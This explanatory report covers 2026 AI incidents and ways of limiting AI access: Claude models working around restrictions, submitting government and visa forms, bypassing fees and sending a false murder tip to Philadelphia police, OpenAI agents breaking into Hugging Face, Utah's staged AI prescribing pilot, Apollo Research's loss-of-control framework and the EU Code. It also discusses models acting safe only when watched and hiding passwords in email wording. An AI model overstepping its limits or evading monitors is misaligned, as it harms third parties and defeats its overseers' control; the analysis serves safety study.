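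Automated monitors that block an action in progress fall between the two. They work separately from the model, so its momentum doesn't weaken them, but they have to detect the harmful action. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these cases. The filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two. Anthropic also tightened its test environments and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes.

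Telling the research model that it could quit an impossible task worked much better than a prohibition. Anthropic told the model that if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, it could end the task with a certain command and give its reason, without penalty. In every replay from the point where its target went down, the model used this option within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Letting an agent report that it can't finish has almost no downside for an owner, and these replays are the most direct evidence so far that it helps.

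In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

### Forms, fees and fetched pages

Hacking tests with the safeguards off are an unusual setting. Anthropic next widened its search to other runs where Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allow access so Claude can attempt real tasks. The results appeared on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

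Anthropic describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that Claude obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. In *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Stan (2026) reports that some of the forms were for visas.

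Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them anyway. The browser it used to read the page could also submit forms, much as a general web connection had let OpenAI's agents publish what they were only meant to find. An owner who wants a browser only for reading has to remove its ability to send forms, or have the harness hold each submission until a person approves it.

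### The false tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model was working through randomly selected web pages, making up an example task for each one and carrying it out, as it had been assigned to do. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police take tips about unsolved killings. Claude submitted the form with invented information, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

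The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the tip arrived. Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

The department made the case public two days later. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," it said, and called on technology companies to take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the department was angry partly because it had heard nothing for months.

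Nobody had asked Claude to deceive the police, but sending a tip is the obvious thing to do on a page for submitting tips, so the assignment led almost directly to the false report. Because the pages were random, the people who set the assignment could not have checked in advance what each one would let the model do. R(T) included every form on every page that might be selected.

Sending the tip also required no unusual ability. Unlike the network connection on Zero Energy, a web form is dangerous even when a weak model uses it, because anything that can type into the form can send a falsehood to whoever reads the replies. A more capable model could write a more convincing falsehood. The police site's records listed Haiku's tip as spam, but a superintelligence could write one that a detective would spend weeks investigating.

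### Was the impact minimal?

Anthropic says that the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the four intrusions. It is probably right about the harm actually done. The tip had no effect, and Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

Rijo objects that outsiders can't check this. Anthropic investigated itself, and its report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong. The share matters most, because without it "minimal" could describe very different situations. If Anthropic had found a hypothetical five false submissions in 1,000 runs, a million similar tasks would produce about 5,000 more. If the same five came from 10 million runs, a million tasks would probably produce none or one.

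Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The review found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. This suggests that such intrusions had been rare at Anthropic, although the company's first search had missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth case. METR has agreed to investigate the intrusions independently.

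The harm in Philadelphia was also small because the tip was marked as spam, which was not Anthropic's doing. A tip that named an innocent person and reached an investigator would have been more serious, and nothing in the test would have prevented it. Anthropic measures the impact by what happened. Even if its assessment is correct, the police's objection stands, because they were objecting to a risk they had never agreed to take and did not hear about for almost three months.

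### Testing without the live web

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The company says the new tools blocked every case in the October report. Because it already knew about those cases, the result is weaker evidence that the tools would block ones nobody has thought of. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced restoring access.

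The measure is narrower than OpenAI's suspension of tool use, since it applies only to evaluations and lets the models keep their other tools. It is also a fully technical limit, because a model with no connection can't submit a form, however long it has been working.

Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on real websites when it tests them on imitations. This matters because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says, a claim about safety is "only as sound as the eval behind it". When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in the replica of the Mythos 5 case, they always said first that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic can't be sure that they would do the same on the real internet. A test on the live web would settle this, but it could lead to another false tip or something worse.

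Site owners could ease this dilemma by agreeing to host tests on working copies of their sites, with staff who know that an AI may write to them. The dilemma would be harder to resolve when testing a superintelligence, because it would recognise the copy more easily and could do far more damage in a single live test.

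## Widening access in stages: an AI that prescribes medicine in Utah

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their models' access after something went wrong. Another approach is to give a system one small power, watch how it uses it, and widen that power as the system builds a good record. Utah is trying this with medicine. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a digital health startup, began a one-year pilot there in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Nolla says no US state regulator had authorised an AI to do this before.

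### What the AI can prescribe

A patient fills out a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The service is only for adults with mild to moderate acne, and the AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. Human clinicians handle anything else. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the AI has to choose from a set of preapproved treatments and can't compose its own prescription.

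This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from its owners' list. If Nolla's list had 16 treatments, the AI would have four bits of choice per patient. But the oracle's owners decide what to do with each answer, whereas the AI's choice takes effect without anyone's approval in the later stages of the pilot. The AI therefore has an action tool, though a very narrow one.

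Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence, so Nolla also needed permission. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product "for a limited, supervised period", but only together with the agency that regulates the profession. Nolla's permission is set out in a contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla may provide only the services described in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change. Its terms of service must not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

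Nolla's permission ends after twelve months unless the parties extend the agreement, whereas most software keeps its access until somebody removes it. Nolla may also need federal permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal rules, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

### From approval to spot checks

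Nolla plans three stages. The AI can choose from the same kinds of treatment throughout, but physicians check its choices later and less often.

| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 more | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
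| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None announced |

These details come from Nolla's announcement, as quoted by ABC News. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. If 500 patients joined evenly over the eight weeks of stage two, an AI that began making the same mistake with everyone could affect about 60 of them before a weekly review, but only about nine before a daily one.

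To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The owner of a more dangerous system would also need to decide in advance what would send it back a stage, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result once customers depend on the service.

Utah may soon distinguish between these kinds of review in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft bill of 24 November that defines "meaningful review" of medical AI. A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and have the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or having a clinician approve outputs with too little time to judge them would not count. By this definition,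 only stage one of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. An AI that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary state agreement like Nolla's, and whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice like any other health care provider.

### What 500 clean cases prove

Suppose each prescription has the same unknown probability p of causing a serious error, and that errors are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely:

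(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were higher than this bound, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A perfect record over 500 cases would still be compatible with serious harm to three in every 500 patients. To rule out a rate above one in a million, Nolla would need three million cases without serious harm. The first two stages would cover about 600 patients in twelve weeks if each ran for its minimum length. At that pace, reaching three million would take about 1,150 years. A bigger service would reach that number sooner, but it would still have to expose three million people to a risk that it had not yet ruled out.

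The conditions for moving to the next stage are also easier to meet than they seem. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without an incident, and a 55% chance of getting through all 600 in the first two stages. The agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which could happen even if the true disagreement rate were about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams.

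In stage three, the monthly sample has a 10% chance of including any given bad prescription. It takes 29 bad prescriptions for the sample to be 95% likely to include at least one (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%). Some would be discovered sooner because physicians review every reported side effect and patients check in weekly.

A short list of treatments means more cases, and so more evidence, for each one. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. That is more than twice as many patients as in Nolla's first two stages. But if each patient renewed one drug and every drug were equally popular, there would be only six or seven patients per drug. Seven cases without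 an error would leave an upper bound of about 35% on the AI's error rate for a drug, so the AI could be dangerous with one drug and still have an excellent overall record.

### The record so far

Nolla does not appear to have published any results from the pilot by early December 2026, though it sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Nolla also says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure doesn't show whether any of the recommendations they disagreed with were dangerous.

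In Doctronic's published results for its first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This would fall short of Nolla's 95% target, though the tasks are different. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

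In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend that pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. They argued that the board was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that each agreement is a controlled test, and the pilot continued. The state involved board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

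### How a superintelligence could pass every stage

The 3/n rule applies only if later cases resemble the earlier ones. Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. A clean record of treating adults' acne is weak evidence about either. It is also weaker evidence about a new version of the AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, did not predict what its successor would do. The count should therefore restart from zero whenever the patients, the treatments or the model change substantially. People would want a superintelligence largely for problems that nobody has solved before, so its cases might never be similar enough for the count to be good evidence about later ones.

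Wider access can also change what an AI could gain by misbehaving. Prescribing the wrong cream would not help an AI escape its owners' control, even if it wanted to. Such an AI might have no reason to misbehave until it received a tool powerful enough for an escape to succeed, and its record up to then would be spotless.

The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use, because a model can suspect a test and still act as usual. Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's July evaluation, and newer models behaved better in follow-up tests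 of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

Collecting more cases does not solve this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system's owners start out thinking there is an 80% chance that it is safe, a 10% chance that it harms 1% of patients whether or not anyone is watching, and a 10% chance that it is safe only while someone is watching. They then watch 500 cases and see no harm.

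| Possibility | Before | After 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 80% | 88.8% |
| Openly dangerous | 10% | 0.07% |
| Safe only while watched | 10% | 11.1% |

The record nearly rules out that the system is openly dangerous, but it slightly raises the chance that the system is safe only while watched. A million more clean cases would leave that chance at 11.1%, because a system that is always safe and one that is safe only while watched produce the same record.

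Bad behaviour in a suspected test is more informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated copies of the July evaluation, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

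Random checks can help if the system can't tell which cases a physician will review, because its behaviour in those cases should then match its behaviour in the rest. An AI that receives only face scans and answers to a form has little information for predicting a review, and there is no sign that Nolla's AI behaves differently when physicians are watching. A superintelligence with wider access might work out when people check and how closely. It might also risk being checked if a single unreviewed action could achieve its goal.

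Finally, people can learn from early errors only if they survive them. If a patient in Utah has a serious reaction, physicians can treat the patient and Nolla can't move to the next stage. After an irreversible loss of control, nobody could send the system back a stage. Even a serious error rate of one in a million may be too high for a system that works fast enough. At ten million tasks a day, it would make ten serious errors daily.

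### Keeping the power small

Defenders of staged access can reply that a misleading record does little damage if the AI's power is narrow and people can take it back. Even if Nolla's AI were secretly malicious, the worst it could do through its prescriptions would be to choose the most unsuitable treatment on the list for every patient until someone noticed. Some patients would suffer, but prescribing from the list would not let the AI empty a bank account or attack a company. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the security rule that a system gets only the access its task requires.

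The reply is good because it doesn't depend on the system's motives. But it works only if the power is as narrow as it looks, which OpenAI's package service was not, and if people can undo the power's effects as well as withdraw it. Patients can stop using an unsuitable cream, for example, but nobody can recall a method for breaking encryption once it has been published.

Nolla's stages loosen supervision but don't add treatments, so the worst possible prescription is no worse in stage three than in stage one, though more patients could receive it before anyone noticed. Adding oral drugs or younger patients would require a signed change to the agreement. It would also make sense to separate decisions about a superintelligence's supervision from decisions about its powers. Its owners could relax their checks on a power if they could tolerate the worst outcome, but a good record with that power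 would not justify granting a new one that could lead to an intolerable outcome.

A power can also become harder to take back the longer an AI has it. Switching the AI off during stage one would inconvenience at most 100 people. But Fadul hopes the service will free dermatologists to spend more time on melanoma, and if it does, switching the AI off years later could send many thousands of acne patients back to clinics that no longer have time for them.

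## Deciding access tool by tool: Apollo Research's framework and the EU Code of Practice

It is easier for an owner to refuse an AI a new tool than to take one away once people depend on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) therefore gives owners a list of questions to answer before they connect an AI to any tool. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models are now also accountable to a regulator for some of these decisions.

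### Why the framework starts with access

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on ability thresholds. A company tests each model and adds safeguards once the model can do something dangerous. Stix and colleagues would like to handle loss of control the same way, but they think the science isn't ready. Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need to escape control, what those abilities consist of, and how much of each would be too much. For example, they haven't settled whether a system would need to be able to copy itself.

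The companies' thresholds differ too. In 2025, a model reached Anthropic's first threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Google DeepMind's if it had substantially sped up AI progress. A model could cross one and not the other. There is also no agreed way to judge a model that falls just short of several thresholds.

Owners have more direct control over what they connect to a model and what they let it do. The framework therefore covers the deployment context (the task and its setting), affordances and permissions.

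| What reviewers examine | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | How bad would a failure be? Could it spread to connected systems before anyone could respond? Should the deployment go ahead at all? |
| Each affordance | Does the task need it? What else could the system do with it? |
| Each permission | What is the least that the task needs? How much oversight would people give up? |

For every affordance and permission, reviewers also ask whether the system could talk people into granting more.

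Two AI systems in the same organisation can need very different treatment. One that transcribes old documents for an army poses little danger, but one that helps choose targets could cause a disaster. Stix and colleagues suggest treating critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Including AI research looks well judged after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 from inside an AI company's own test environment.

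The questions about affordances and permissions apply least privilege, a security rule that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It says that a program should have only the access its task requires. A payroll program, for example, should be able to read salaries but not medical records, so that a fault in the program can't expose those records. The rule works best when people know what a task requires. If the task is to cure a disease, nobody can say in advance which databases, laboratories and computers the AI will need, and an owner who wants results will tend to grant more access rather than less.

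Reviewers who focus on access still need to understand a model's abilities. On Zero Energy, the same network connection was useless to GPT-5.6 Sol but enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to take control. Stix and colleagues allow for this by having reviewers repeat the process whenever the risk changes, including when a more capable model replaces an older one. But reviewers can't judge what the new model could do with an old connection without knowing its abilities, and the framework was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge.

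### An email assistant

Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that summarises and answers a user's email. Its makers propose to connect it to the internet and to the user's mail, calendar and files, and to let it read, send and delete messages and download attachments.

The reviewers first consider how much harm a leak from the inbox could cause. A leak from an inbox full of newsletters would be a nuisance, while a leak from some government inboxes could endanger lives. In the example, the stakes are low. The reviewers then remove internet access and the ability to delete messages, because the task requires neither. The assistant can answer email without the internet, and it can tidy the inbox by archiving messages, which the user can reverse.

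They also look for ways to narrow the access that remains:

- The assistant can open only one folder of files, which the user fills.
- It sees when the user is busy but not what the appointments are.
- It downloads only low-risk types of attachment, up to a certain size, or none at all.
- It reads the current conversation instead of the whole inbox.

These limits make the assistant less useful. For instance, if it sees only the current conversation, it can't look up what the user promised a client last month.

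Permission to send can also come in degrees. In the table below, each level includes the ones above it.

| Level | What the assistant could newly do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Leave an important message out of a summary | The user can open the original |
| Draft | Put a false or careless statement in a reply | The user decides whether to send it |
| Send to known contacts | Make promises or reveal secrets in the user's name | The list of contacts |
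| Send to anyone | Contact strangers, companies and other AI systems | Only whatever checks the harness makes |

The largest step is from drafting to sending, because a user can correct a bad draft, but a mistake in a message the assistant sends itself takes effect before the user sees it. Opening the recipient list to everyone could also let the assistant use its email account to obtain other services. Claude Mythos 5, for example, needed an email address before it could publish its malicious package.

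The protection the third level gives depends on who counts as a known contact. If the list includes everyone who has ever written to the user, a stranger can join it by sending one message. If the assistant can edit the address book, it can add anybody. The list limits the assistant only if the user alone can change it and the harness blocks all other addresses. A written instruction would be much weaker, because a model may soon stop following it, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays.

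Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their example leaves out attackers. This is a large omission for an inbox, because anyone who knows the address can send the assistant hidden instructions. An assistant that can only draft replies would then show the user a strange draft, but one that can send to anyone might forward the user's mail to the attacker.

### Why reviewers have to consider tools together

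If one reviewer lets an AI assistant read all of a user's files and another lets it send email, the assistant can leak any of those files, though neither permission alone would allow this. Reviewers therefore have to check combinations of tools, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tools form 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. At 20 minutes a pair, checking all 45 would take 15 hours. Some dangers arise only when three or more tools are combined, and ten tools form 1,013 combinations of two or more (2^10 − 10 − 1). At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take more than eight working weeks.

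Reviewers can save time by looking for one kind of harm at a time. A simple leak needs one tool that brings in private information and one that can send information out. If four of the ten tools do the first and three do the second, there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs to check. This shortcut finds only the harms that reviewers have thought of. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an assistant with access to both the inbox and the internet could take over the user's other accounts. A search for leaked files would miss this. The risk of account takeover is a better reason to refuse internet access than the one given in the example, which is only that the assistant can manage without it.

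The user can prevent the file leak by restricting either tool. They could block the assistant from opening private files, which works even when nobody is paying attention, or they could approve each message before it goes out. If the assistant sends 60 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes half an hour a day, and the user may soon start approving messages unread. Checking only messages with attachments would be quicker, but the assistant could still paste a file's contents into a message.

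The difference would be greater with a superintelligence, which could hide information in its choice of words. Suppose it could phrase each email in 1,024 equally natural ways. Each email could then carry 10 hidden bits to a recipient who knew the code, and eight emails could carry an 80-bit password. A user who read every word would see only ordinary emails. But the assistant can't pass on a password that it has never seen and can't work out.

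### Working backwards from wrong answers

An organisation with hundreds of tools and permissions has to decide which to restrict first. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest using an AI's mistakes as a guide:

1. Test the AI on questions that resemble the work it will do.
2. For each wrong answer that it gives often enough to be more than chance, list the affordances and permissions it would need to act on that answer.
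3. Restrict those that the wrong answers need and the right answer doesn't.

If W is everything the wrong answers require and C is everything the correct one requires, the owner restricts whatever is in W but not in C. This applies the principle of least privilege, with a test to identify the excess access.

Their example is an AI that helps a US intelligence agency classify documents. It receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines have a classification mark. An analyst with clearance only for secret material asks for a summary.

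The AI should suggest marks for a human classifier to confirm, leave the unmarked lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst it has done so. It would be wrong to mark every unmarked line top secret without telling anyone, because that classifies too much. It would also be wrong to mark them all unclassified or use them in the summary without a mark, because either could give top-secret information to someone without clearance.

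Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong responses might use. The correct response doesn't need two of them: permission to write marks into the notes and permission to draw on unmarked lines in a summary. Removing these two permissions blocks all three wrong responses and still lets the AI do its job.

This untested example assumes that the owner can enforce the restrictions. That is difficult because the AI has to read the unmarked lines to suggest marks for them. If the same AI then writes the summary, the owner has to trust it to leave those lines out. It would be stricter to have a separate copy of the AI write the summary and to give that copy only the lines already marked secret or lower.

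Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may be unrealistic or leave out important cases, and that the AI may recognise them as tests. A more basic problem is that if a superintelligence answered every question correctly, W would be empty and the method would restrict nothing. Correct answers also don't guarantee good conduct. In simulated tests, Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say that an attack would do harm.

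### How the limits could give way

Stix and colleagues expect their framework to help now and in the near future, but say it may fail later for two reasons. Economic and strategic pressure to widen access will grow as AI gets better at complex work. More advanced systems may also persuade or compel people to grant them access, or get around the limits without asking, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

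An owner can reduce the risk of persuasion by giving the AI no way to request more access. In the email example, the makers have to decide whether the assistant may ask to search old messages. Such requests would make it more useful, though some users would accept them without considering the consequences. But a superintelligence that talks to its users could ask in conversation even if the makers provided no button for it.

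If the limits fail, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which at least one advanced AI has enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control, or could obtain them without further help. People might create this state by putting a capable system in charge of something critical. The system might also create it by exploiting security flaws to widen its own access. Apollo Research notes that both could happen together.

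Stix and colleagues compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg, which is harmless unless something ignites it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction in a system whose goals are fine. As an example of a malfunction, they cite GPT-3's failure to process a rare string of characters. When users asked what the string meant, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

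They argue that nobody can guarantee the absence of both kinds of failure for as long as a system is in use. Every change to the model, its tools or its task creates a new risk, so they conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If each change carries the same independent probability q of a loss of control, the chance of at least one in n changes is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

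With q at 0.1%, a thousand changes would bring the total to about 63%. But if the first change carried a 1% risk and better safeguards halved the risk with each later change, the total would stay below 2% however many changes followed. The argument shows that people can't rule out a loss of control. Showing that one is likely would also require showing that safety won't improve fast enough, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate these probabilities.

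The argument is also weaker for malfunctions than for misalignment. A glitch like GPT-3's could do great damage in a system that runs a power grid, but a random fault is less likely than misalignment to make the system resist shutdown.

For a superintelligence, the most important part of the definition is that the system "could independently acquire" the access it needs. Even a superintelligence given only a few tools might therefore put society in a state of vulnerability. Stix and colleagues first recommend avoiding this state, if necessary by not deploying a system at all. If society does enter it, people would need several layers of defence for as long as it lasts, including tests, monitoring, technical limits and emergency plans.

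### What the EU Code requires when tools change

Companies under pressure to widen access are more likely to hold back if a regulator can make their competitors follow the same rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

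The chapter lists access to tools, including other AI systems, as a possible source of systemic risk, along with access to computing power and to physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The mention of other AI systems would cover the public chatbot that OpenAI's model contacted in September. The list doesn't forbid these kinds of access, but developers have to take them into account when they assess a model.

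Companies also have to test the model with tools like those it will have in use, so a company that plans to sell a model with a browser can't rely solely on tests without one. This rule addresses a problem seen on ARC-AGI-3, where one model's score depended heavily on its harness.

A developer that later gives the model more tools must do a new full risk assessment if the change is large enough to undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. It must finish the assessment and update its report to the EU's AI Office before releasing the change. Adding a browser would probably meet this threshold, unlike adding a weather service. A developer that considered each small tool separately might never reach the threshold, even if the tools were dangerous in combination. The Code refers to a material change in the model's affordances, so the better reading is that small additions count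 together.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. For loss of control, developers have to define acceptable risk using tiers of capability, and they may add other measures, such as a model's propensities. Stix and colleagues think nobody can yet set these thresholds well. Under the Code, then, tool access affects how developers assess a model, but the limit on acceptable risk depends mainly on the model's capabilities.

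Developers must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report that their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a short deadline is of little use if detection is slow. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents only on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in.

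The largest gap is that the chapter applies only to model developers. They have to consider how others are likely to use a model, but the firm that makes an email assistant usually decides whether the assistant can send messages. The Code doesn't bind that firm unless it also develops the model.

### What is in force in December 2026

The Act's duties for model developers have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The AI Office sent developers its first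 formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

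The regulator is small for this task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A team this small depends heavily on what companies tell it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

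Other parts of the Act will apply to some organisations that build or use AI systems, including in high-risk fields such as hiring. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates. Until then, the Act gives the EU much more power over companies that develop the most advanced models than over businesses that connect those models to tools.

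Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the July attack would not have qualified on that ground. The law doesn't limit which tools a model may have.

### Ordinary safeguards or a firm line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege can handle most of these decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's abilities from the power people give it. They expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, where a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail early. They also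 doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a useful concept, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn from mistakes.

Utah's prescribing pilot is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The incidents of 2026 partly support their view, because OpenAI had switched off several ordinary safeguards and ordinary security work ended the attacks. But nobody at OpenAI decided to give its agents access to Hugging Face. The agents found that access themselves, so granting power slowly would not have prevented it unless the barriers had also held. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. That work becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

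In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked, argued that the risk to people grows as they give up more control. They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then also whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without constraints that people have set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose building top-level systems but accept less autonomous agents that people can still control.

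One of their examples is from 1980, when US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and found it was wrong. A fully autonomous system might have retaliated before anyone could check.

Both groups would allow an email assistant that sends messages to a fixed list of contacts. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept an agent with a code interpreter and an open internet connection after enough successful trials with good monitoring, whereas Mitchell and her colleagues would refuse it regardless of its record. An advantage of their rule is that it doesn't require estimating how likely the agent is to misbehave.

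However, a rule against full autonomy is harder to apply than it looks. Coding agents already write and run programs every day, and they stay below the top level only while their constraints hold. The July agents were supposed to be confined to their sandboxes. For the rule to work, someone therefore has to test the constraints, and competitors in other countries have to follow the rule too.

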